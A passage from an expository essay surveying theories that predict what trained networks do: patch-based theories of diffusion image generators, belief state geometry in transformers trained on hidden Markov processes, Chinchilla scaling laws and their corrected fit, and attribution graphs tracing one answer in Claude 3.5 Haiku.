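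As a further check, Kamb and Ganguli changed the network's design. They trained ResNets that treat images as wrapping around at the edges, and removed the theory's special treatment of edges to match. The median was 0.94 on CIFAR10. On MNIST it was only 0.77, but copying fell to 0.15, and both the theory and the network produced patterns that looked more like texture than digits.

The theory used 20 steps to turn noise into a picture, while the networks used 150. When the networks also used 20, the median on CIFAR10 fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for the ResNet and from 0.90 to 0.82 for the UNet. One would expect equal step counts to improve the match, and Kamb and Ganguli have no theoretical explanation for the drop.

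### The fitted patch size

The assumptions of locality and equivariance do not determine the patch size, and Kamb and Ganguli had no other way to predict it, so they measured it on the trained networks. At each step, they compared the network's estimate of the noise with the estimates of ELS machines that used various patch sizes, and chose the size that typically matched best. The patches were large at the start, when the picture is mostly noise, and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end.

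The patch size is therefore fitted, as one whole number for each of the 20 steps. Twenty numbers cannot account for the agreement on their own, because each CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and the same 20 numbers are used for all 100 pictures. But fitting them weakens the claim that the theory follows from the design of the network. The ResNet's design limits it to a 17 × 17 patch when it calculates one step for one pixel, but the UNet can use the whole picture, so nothing in its design forces it to rely on 3 × 3 patches at the end.

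Kamb and Ganguli also chose between the ELS and LS machines partly by which one fit better. They suggest that the UNet learned to use absolute position on CelebA because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing which machine did better.

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of the picture and so violate the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tried the ELS machine on a published UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR10. They kept the patch sizes from their ResNet, so this time they fitted nothing to the network itself. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In the most common type of result, the network drew a recognisable object where the ELS machine drew a jumble of patches with a similar layout. Attention evidently contributes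 something that the theory leaves out, and often makes the object recognisable.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the statistics of the training images rather than from convolution. They compared trained networks with the Wiener filter, which gives the best estimate of the clean image that a fixed weighted sum of noisy pixel values can give. The filter has no layers and no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Its weights depend only on the noise level and on how strongly pixels in the training images vary together, yet it relies on nearby pixels in much the same way as the networks do.

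A calculation with two pixels shows why neighbouring pixels can become less useful for estimating a pixel as noise decreases. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, with values measured relative to their averages, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because there is little noise left to average away. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level. In ordinary photographs, correlation falls with distance, so the useful region is a patch around the pixel that shrinks as the noise is removed.

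Lukoianov and colleagues also report that on specialised sets of pictures the regions a network relies on look drastically different, which would be unexpected if convolution determined them. They then used the Wiener filter to choose the patches for a theory like the LS machine, and the resulting theory matched a trained network's scores better than earlier theories with hand-designed patches did. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) likewise uses the structure of the data to explain why local denoising works.

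These accounts are partly compatible. The data may determine which pixels are worth using, while the architecture limits which ones the network can use. Kamb and Ganguli measured larger patches for the UNet than for the ResNet in the early steps, on the same data, so architecture makes some difference.

Researchers have since compared the rival theories on equal terms. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, point out that all of them average training pictures with different weights, and differ only in which pixels count towards the comparison, how the averages combine and which pictures go in. They reprogrammed each theory in this common form and tested it against NCSN++, a larger diffusion network with attention, using 1,000 samples of noise. On CIFAR10 the results were:

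| Source of the prediction | r² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model (copying) | −0.14 | 0.179 |
| ELS machine | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.055 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, with fitted weights and extra pictures | 0.76 | 0.037 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.015 |

A negative r² in this table means that the prediction is worse than a flat picture of average brightness. The figures can be compared with each other but not directly with Kamb and Ganguli's, since even the copying baseline differs widely between the two studies. By both measures, the Wiener filter predicts the network's pictures better than the ELS machine does, although the filter only takes weighted sums and never refers to an individual training picture. Kamb and Ganguli did not include this baseline, so some of the agreement they found with convolutional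 networks may also be due to simple correlations between pixels.

In the last row, a second network with a different architecture predicts the first network's images with an r² of 0.93, so the two networks share most of what the theories don't predict.

Niedoba and colleagues reached 0.76 by making two changes to their earlier method. They replaced its sharp-edged patches with graded weights, which they trained to imitate another network, and they added pictures generated by that network. By their definitions, the graded weights alone contain about 6.3 million fitted numbers for each noise level on CIFAR10. The changes improve the prediction but make the theory more like a second network.

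### Deriving the patch size

The most obvious gap in the original theory was that its patch sizes were fitted. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) close much of this gap in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* by choosing the patch size without using the network. They set aside about 2,000 training pictures, added noise to them, and chose the patch size that let the theory best restore them from the remaining pictures.

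The theory also explains why there should be a best patch size. A patch that is too small leaves out useful correlations, while one that is too large closely resembles only one training picture, so the theory again predicts copies of training pictures. Copying returns when the information that a noisy patch carries about its source reaches ln N, where N is the number of training pictures. For 10,000 pictures, ln N is about 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one picture.

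When the noise is strong, each pixel supplies an amount of information proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the size of the noise relative to the picture. A patch of width L has L² pixels, so it reaches the threshold when L² is proportional to σ² ln N, and hence

L ∝ σ √(ln N).

Halving the noise halves the width of the patch. Increasing the number of pictures from 10,000 to a million widens it by only about 22 per cent. The formula gives the shrinking patch sizes that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure, and it contains no term for the network's architecture.

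Hunt and colleagues tested the revised theory on UNets with attention and on diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout. Across four sets of pictures, the median r² was between 0.85 and 0.94 after 30 passes through a training set of 10,000 pictures, and between 0.80 and 0.92 after 400 passes. The theory describes these networks better early in training, but it does not predict when or why they depart from it. Hunt and colleagues accept that it leaves out any other tendencies from the architecture or gradient descent, such as a preference for linear functions.

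They also trained networks on two non-overlapping sets of pictures. Given the same noise, the networks produced nearly identical pictures early in training, and so did the theory when applied to each set. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network's new pictures arise by chance from its random starting weights.

Hunt and colleagues used the LS machine for three of the datasets but switched to the ELS machine for CIFAR10 because it matched the networks better, so this choice still depended on the networks. The better match is odd if equivariance comes from convolution, since networks with attention are not equivariant by design. The same rule may suit every position in CIFAR10 because its animals and vehicles appear in many places, in which case the second assumption would also be a claim about the data.

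### A theory that contains the training set

The formula for the ELS machine fits on one line, but using it to predict a picture requires the training set. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, or about 154 million numbers. The ResNet whose outputs the theory predicts has roughly 3.5 million weights. If the training pictures count as part of the theory, the theory contains more than 40 times as many numbers as the network.

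The training pictures arguably shouldn't count as assumptions, because in Hempel and Oppenheim's terms they seem to be particular conditions rather than laws. The same formula worked for digits, clothes, photographs and faces when given the right training pictures. A theory of what training produces also needs the training data as an input. For example, the kernel theory of very wide networks needs the training examples to predict a single output.

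This argument works for the general conclusions, which can be stated briefly and tested without storing any pictures: networks assemble pictures from training patches, the patches shrink as the noise falls, and this leads to extra sleeves. It works less well for predicting a particular picture, because running the network is faster than computing the prediction. On CIFAR10, the ELS machine may compare each pixel's surroundings with up to five million training patches at every step, even when it considers only pictures of the right class. Niedoba and colleagues note that theories of this kind need substantially more computing than the networks they describe.

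The theory is also too long to be a literal account of the network's internals. A ResNet with 3.5 million weights cannot store 154 million pixel values, so it must approximate the weighted average more compactly. Kamb and Ganguli call their theory "completely mechanistically interpretable", but this is true of the ELS machine rather than the network. They checked which input pixels most affect the network's output and found that the region shrinks as the theory predicts, but they did not look for patches or weighted averages in the activations.

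Shorter descriptions exist, but they predict less. On CIFAR10, a Wiener filter needs the average of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair of values, about 4.7 million numbers, and still accounts for much of what NCSN++ generates. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, aim for a description that needs only a handful of numbers. They accept the ELS machine as an explanation but object that it requires a sum over every training patch. Their method, taken from physics, relies on most small-scale details not mattering over long distances.

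Neogi and Iqbal apply this reasoning to the first steps away from pure noise. They write the change in a picture φ as a sum of all the terms that locality and equivariance allow, then work out which terms survive over long distances. If the data have no preferred direction and swapping light and dark makes no difference, two remain:

∂φ/∂ᾱ = g₃∇²φ + g₇φ³.

The first term also describes heat spreading through a metal plate. It implies that for correlations between pixels to reach twice as far, ᾱ must increase by four times as much. In small convolutional models trained on an artificial grid and on MNIST, Neogi and Iqbal found that the information shared by two distant pixels grew as an equation for Brownian motion predicts. The two symmetries suit the artificial grid better than handwritten digits, which look different when turned on their side. The training data now affect the equation only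 through the coefficients g₃ and g₇, so it describes how structure spreads in a typical picture but cannot predict which digit will emerge from a particular sample of noise.

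## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes: internal geometry predicted from the data

The theories of image generators predict a network's outputs but mostly don't explain how the network computes them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a transformer's activations from the random process that produced its training data. The researchers chose the process themselves, so they could calculate the prediction without looking at the network.

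### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov process has several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then stays in that state or moves to another. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that the process is in each hidden state, given the symbols so far.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each persists with probability 0.9. A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit a 0. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 applies Bayes' rule:

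P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The process may then switch, so the probability of A for the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. If a 0 comes next, the same calculation lowers it to 0.404. A 0 followed by a 1 gives 0.505 instead, so the order of the symbols matters.

With two states, a belief state is a point on a line between 0 and 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of all the points an observer can reach the belief state geometry. For some processes it is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the observer applies the same few updates repeatedly.

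### Why the geometry should appear in a network

The argument comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about a process to predict it. The belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A transformer that predicts the next symbol as well as possible should therefore carry the belief state in its activations.

This should hold even for distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol. One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen only 01 knows that the random bit comes next and that a 0 will follow it. For an observer who has seen only 10, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that has only a one-in-four chance of being 0. A network that treated the two cases alike could predict the next symbol equally well but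 would predict the following one badly.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues first tested Mess3, a process with three states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85. Its belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten earlier ones, without giving it the states or the probabilities.

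At each position in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. In this network the list had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded the final layer's list, a, for every possible sequence and calculated the correct belief state, b. They then used a linear probe, which is a linear regression, to find the W and c that brought Wa + c closest to b. The probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02.

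The probe has only 195 fitted numbers for the 88,572 possible contexts of one to ten letters. It did about as well when Shai and colleagues fitted it to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations. They also repeated the regression at several stages of training, though they did not examine a separate group of untrained networks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the network's loss.

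Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than the next-letter probabilities, because the belief state is a linear function of those probabilities. The same is true of the example with A and B, where the probability of a 1 is 0.3 + 0.5 × P(A). Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

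The probe found the RRXOR belief states only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, since the last layer needs only the next-bit probabilities, but joining the layers also makes the regression easier. If the activations merely fell into 36 tight clusters, a probe with this many dimensions could map the clusters to almost any arrangement. The result is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes belief states with the same next-bit probabilities, but weaker evidence that it arranges them as the theory predicts.

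### What optimal prediction does not imply

Once the process is known, the belief states can be calculated without fitting anything. For Mess3, the theory needs only two numbers, one for how often the state changes and one for how reliably the letters indicate the state, while the network has about 140,000 parameters.

Predicting the activations from the belief states requires further assumptions. Like Kamb and Ganguli's theory, this one does not model gradient descent, and it assumes that training comes close to the best possible predictions. It also assumes that the network keeps the information in the belief state at each position. For a recurrent network, which can remember the past only through its current activations, this follows from a theorem. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols.

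Optimal prediction also does not imply that the network stores the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without storing them linearly. Linear storage is therefore a regularity they found in trained networks, and the theory does not explain it.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

An observer updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but an attention layer handles all the earlier positions at once, adding up a vector from each with weights that cannot be negative. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how belief updating would look under these restrictions. The restricted update starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol, calculated as if it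 were the only one seen. Older symbols count for less because the process may have changed state since.

In the example with A and B, the most recent symbol adds 0.182 to the probability of A if it is a 1 and subtracts 0.222 if it is a 0. Each further step multiplies this correction by 0.8, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix.

| Symbols seen | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
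|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 1, 0 | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| 0, 1 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 1, ten times | 0.851 | 1.311 |

The last sum is not a probability, so a later part of the network has to correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues observed both steps in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the sum of corrections. The multilayer perceptron then transformed this fractal into the exact belief states.

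For Mess3, the corrections are multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and attention to earlier symbols faded at about this rate. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign with distance. A single attention head cannot do this because its weights are never negative. As the theory implies, networks with one head did worse on such processes, while networks with two heads learned to use the heads in opposite directions.

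The derivation depends partly on the measurements. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the rate of decay in trained networks, therefore assumed that attention carries out the restricted update, and then derived the detailed attention pattern and the directions of the vectors. The fit worsened when the letters were very informative about the state. They have no formula for what the perceptron does, and they do not explain why gradient descent finds this solution.

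### Several processes at once

Belief states become large when a process has many parts. If two facts are independent, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, their four joint probabilities (0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18) follow from those two numbers. A network could store either the joint probabilities or the separate ones, and the difference in size grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes side by side and gave every combination of their outputs its own symbol, 432 in all, with nothing in the data to show that the symbols had parts. Each process has a belief state of three numbers with a fixed total, which takes two dimensions to store. Storing the five belief states separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while storing them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained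 network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that joint storage would have needed to reach the same percentage. Networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer cannot tell which symbols are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and used more only later. Optimal prediction does not imply this early stage. Shai and colleagues attribute it to a built-in tendency to store the processes separately, which they found by experiment rather than derived.

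*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to processes that influence each other, such as two agents who each respond to the other's last action. It proves that an observer who sees both agents' actions can track each agent separately if their starting states are independent. If one agent's actions are hidden, the observer's beliefs about the two agents can become linked, and the observer may need more dimensions even though the sequence to predict is simpler. For one family of processes, hiding one agent raised the calculated number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. Transformers used 16 dimensions on average when both agents were visible and 27 when one was hidden. The number rose in all ten comparisons, as the theory predicted, although the networks used more dimensions than the theory required.

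### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a researcher can calculate the belief state from the activations, but the network itself may never calculate it. If the activations only recorded the last few symbols, a probe might still calculate an approximate belief state from them. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether their networks used the belief states to carry out Bayesian updates.

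A more direct test is to change the supposed belief state and observe the output. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those implied by the new belief state. Mixing the old and new belief states gave intermediate predictions. The method failed to steer the network on some processes, but where it worked, the results are strong evidence that the output depends on the representation.

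Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six pretrained open language models. They filled the prompt with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process and left the weights unchanged. Across 40 processes, the best probes predicted the belief states from the models' activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief states better than the next-letter probabilities could.

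One of their controls shows that a high R² can be misleading. They gave the models letters drawn independently, and calculated what an observer would have believed if the letters had come from the original process. The models had no reason to track these beliefs, yet the probes recovered them surprisingly well for most of the main examples. Sequences from the original process usually gave a higher R², and this difference, rather than the R² itself, supports the theory.

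Balcells and colleagues also inserted new belief states at the last ten positions. Inserting them in the final third of the layers shifted the models' predictions to roughly what the new beliefs implied, while inserting random beliefs did not. But a belief state includes the odds for the next letter, and those odds alone may have caused the shift. They did not settle whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. They also chose processes that the models predicted well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

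### Ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues studied language models, but they still used sequences from artificial processes. Any sequence of words can come from some hidden Markov process if the process may have infinitely many states. But nobody knows what the states are for English or how they change, so nobody can calculate the geometry that a language model should have. Shai and colleagues add that the exact belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them in some way that the theory does not yet specify.

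Jerpelea (2026) got around this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a known hidden variable to text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a variable moved around a ring of eight states, each of which pushed the model's activations in a different direction. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the documents, and a probe recovered the belief state from it with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was still 0.41 on the same documents for a transformer trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognising how each state affects the choice of words, and only a little from knowing the order of the ring.

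Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state and looked for a ring among the eight averages. The correct order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders and explained 38 per cent of the variation. The effect is modest, because the average over all orders is necessarily two sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in the language model Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. Such text has no known hidden states to look for, so Levinson grouped related features of the activations and picked out 13 groups that seemed to form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. If such a shape represents a belief state, a position in it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the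 interior of the shape, and none of the three control groups did.

Levinson could test only one of these five groups by intervention, because the corners of the other four had no reliable interpretation. In the fifth, the corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced the intended kind of text slightly more often than in the best control (a score of 0.42, compared with 0.36). The second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text. Inside the triangle, where a belief divided among several states should matter most, position predicted the next word no better than a single feature did. Levinson presents these results as preliminary, and they do not yet show that the model tracks belief states in ordinary text.

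## Large language models: predictable loss and partly described behaviour

Researchers can predict one number about a large language model, its loss, before they train it, even without knowing the hidden process behind ordinary English. The formulas that predict the loss, known as scaling laws, help companies decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Mechanistic interpretability provides accounts of what a model does with a particular sentence, but these cover much less.

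### A formula for the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

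In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. With α = 0.34, doubling N reduces the second term by about 21 per cent.

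Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Chinchilla was roughly four times as large as the largest models used to fit the formula and had nearly three times as much data, so predicting its loss meant extrapolating. With the team's constants, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or 1.92.

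These constants later turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each point. They excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
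| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss due to model size, at 70 billion parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to data, at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also made the constants look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

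The two predictions of the loss differ by only 0.05, but the original constants imply that the best use of a computing budget is to train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The lower ratio agrees with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla and with two other methods in their paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it also holds under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters.

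### Five fitted numbers

All five constants are fitted to data. We cannot derive an α of about 0.35 from the design of a transformer or from the training rule. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives separate constants for each dataset and experimental design, so they do not carry over from one case to the next as constants of nature would.

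Researchers also choose the shape of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and compares it with the old one on the same training runs. Both fit almost perfectly, explaining 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation. But when the researchers extrapolated to models with more parameters, the new formula's error was about a third of the old one's. A close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence that a formula is the right one.

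Scaling laws are still a considerable achievement as predictions. They are very short, they predict how models that nobody has yet trained will perform, and they could easily be wrong. Simon compares them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which began as regularities in measurements and were explained only later.

Several explanations have been proposed, most of them based on properties of the data. One assumes that a model learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², then a model that has learned the first n skills still fails on a share of cases roughly proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. Another starts from the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line but about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions, so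 learning is slower when the data vary in more dimensions. A third attributes part of the loss to interference between features, because a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Each of these accounts produces a power law, so measuring one doesn't show which account is right. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also cites networks trained on random walks, whose loss followed a power law although the data contained none. A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts the right exponent before anyone has measured it.

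### Predicting an exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues attempt this for models that are large enough, and trained for long enough, that only data limit their performance. Their derivation uses two measurements of a body of text.

The first is how much each extra token of context helps. If a reader knows the previous n tokens, some uncertainty about the next one remains. This uncertainty falls towards a limit as n grows, and the part above the limit is roughly proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them. Its strength at a distance of n tokens is roughly proportional to n^(−b). (The paper calls this exponent β, but it is unrelated to the β in the formula for the loss.)

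The derivation has three steps:

1. A training set of P tokens gives only an estimate of each connection, with a random error of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the connection at that distance is stronger than the error, so n^(−b) must be larger than P^(−1/2).
2. The longest useful context is therefore proportional to P^(1/2b).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is the uncertainty at the longest useful context, which is proportional to P^(−γ/2b).

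The predicted exponent is thus γ/(2b). For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and b is 0.88, which gives 0.185. Ten times as much text should lengthen the useful context by a factor of about 3.7 and reduce the excess loss by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and b is 0.94, so the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted reduction is about 28 per cent.

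The researchers trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the slopes of the measured curves were close to these predictions. The theory also implies that the learning curves for short and long contexts should all fall on one curve when suitably rescaled. This is a more demanding test than matching one slope, and the measured curves approximately passed it.

Cagnetta and colleagues describe the theory as having no free parameters, and it does not use the slope that it predicts. But γ depends on the uncertainty after long contexts, which nobody can measure directly because such contexts almost never repeat. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, so the theory depends partly on the kind of network it describes. This circularity is limited, because they obtained similar values from several designs, including some that were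 not transformers, and because they measured how loss falls with context for a fixed amount of data, while the theory predicts how loss falls with the amount of data.

Other parts of the argument depend on judgement or further measurement. In the Wikipedia articles, connections between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. The researchers used the first rate because their models' useful contexts fell in that range. The third step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. They checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The derivation does not show why deep transformers should satisfy it.

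The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far fewer than commercial models handle. The theory also predicts one exponent but not the size of the excess loss, which has to be measured. Simon finds that no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings, but still cites this work as recent progress.

### The need for a theory of natural data

If the exponent depends on the text, a theory of language models needs a theory of text. The general reason is that no single learning method can generalise on arbitrary data (the no-free-lunch theorem). Gradient descent on a transformer works for languages, images and proteins, so these kinds of data must have something in common that it exploits.

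In most languages, the frequency of a word falls as a power of its rank (Zipf's law), so a few words are very common and most are rare. Images and sounds also have power laws, and both text and images have parts made of smaller parts. Simon wants to know the smallest set of such statistics that is enough to predict what a network learns, and whether that set changes with the network or the stage of training. For the exponent of the data-limited loss, γ and b may be enough, but most other questions about a language model require more than two numbers.

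For example, suppose we swapped the words "Austin" and "Houston" throughout any training text. If each name is a single token, every measure of uncertainty and every strength of connection stays the same, and so do γ and b. The scaling law would therefore predict the same loss, but a model trained on the altered text would learn that the capital of Texas is Houston.

### What a predicted loss leaves out

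The same gap exists for models trained on the same text, because the loss is an average. A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, but does not show which tokens it predicts well. Suppose a test has only two tokens to predict, a capital city and the last word of a rhyme. One model gives the right city a probability of 0.9 and the right rhyme 0.1, and another does the reverse. Both have a loss of 1.20, but only the first is useful for geography.

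In a realistic test, a single answer hardly affects the average loss. If a question appears once in a million tokens and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss falls by less than 0.000005. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E alone is 0.03, about 6,000 times as large. A scaling law could therefore be very accurate and still not help predict when a model will learn the answer.

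The formula also applies to the model at the end of its first and longest stage of training. People normally use a system built around a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a language model only returns probabilities for the next token, while the system chooses a token and may add instructions, software tools or other models. The system's behaviour depends heavily on these additions, so even a complete theory of the language model would not fully predict it.

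### One traced answer

To explain a particular answer, researchers have to examine the model's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which internal features influenced which others in producing one output.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network that imitates the model's multilayer perceptrons using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and removed the weakest links.

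In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features together raised the score for "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely entirely on the intermediate step.

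The researchers tested this account by replacing the activity of the Texas features with activity for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had simply memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals go with Austin, the replacement should not have had this effect.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the model misrepresent the thing. The Texas features meet all three. A probe that recovers a belief state from a network's activations would establish only the first.

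Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. The replacement network is also an imperfect copy. In a companion study of a smaller model, it picked the same next token as the original about half of the time. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms to make up the difference, which leaves part of the computation unexplained. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph may show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the attention heads moved it.

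Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that looking for features in this way already assumes a theory, in which features are rarely active and each corresponds to a direction in the activations. Simon hopes that learning mechanics will eventually show when such assumptions hold and derive them from the data and the training rule. Until then, they are axioms about the interpretation, supported by experiments such as the one that swapped Texas for California.

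Each graph also describes only one prompt. A new question requires a new graph, even though the same features may take part in many answers. Someone might use a collection of graphs as evidence to build a theory of the model, but the graphs alone don't show what the model will do with a sentence that nobody has traced.

### What a model can put into words

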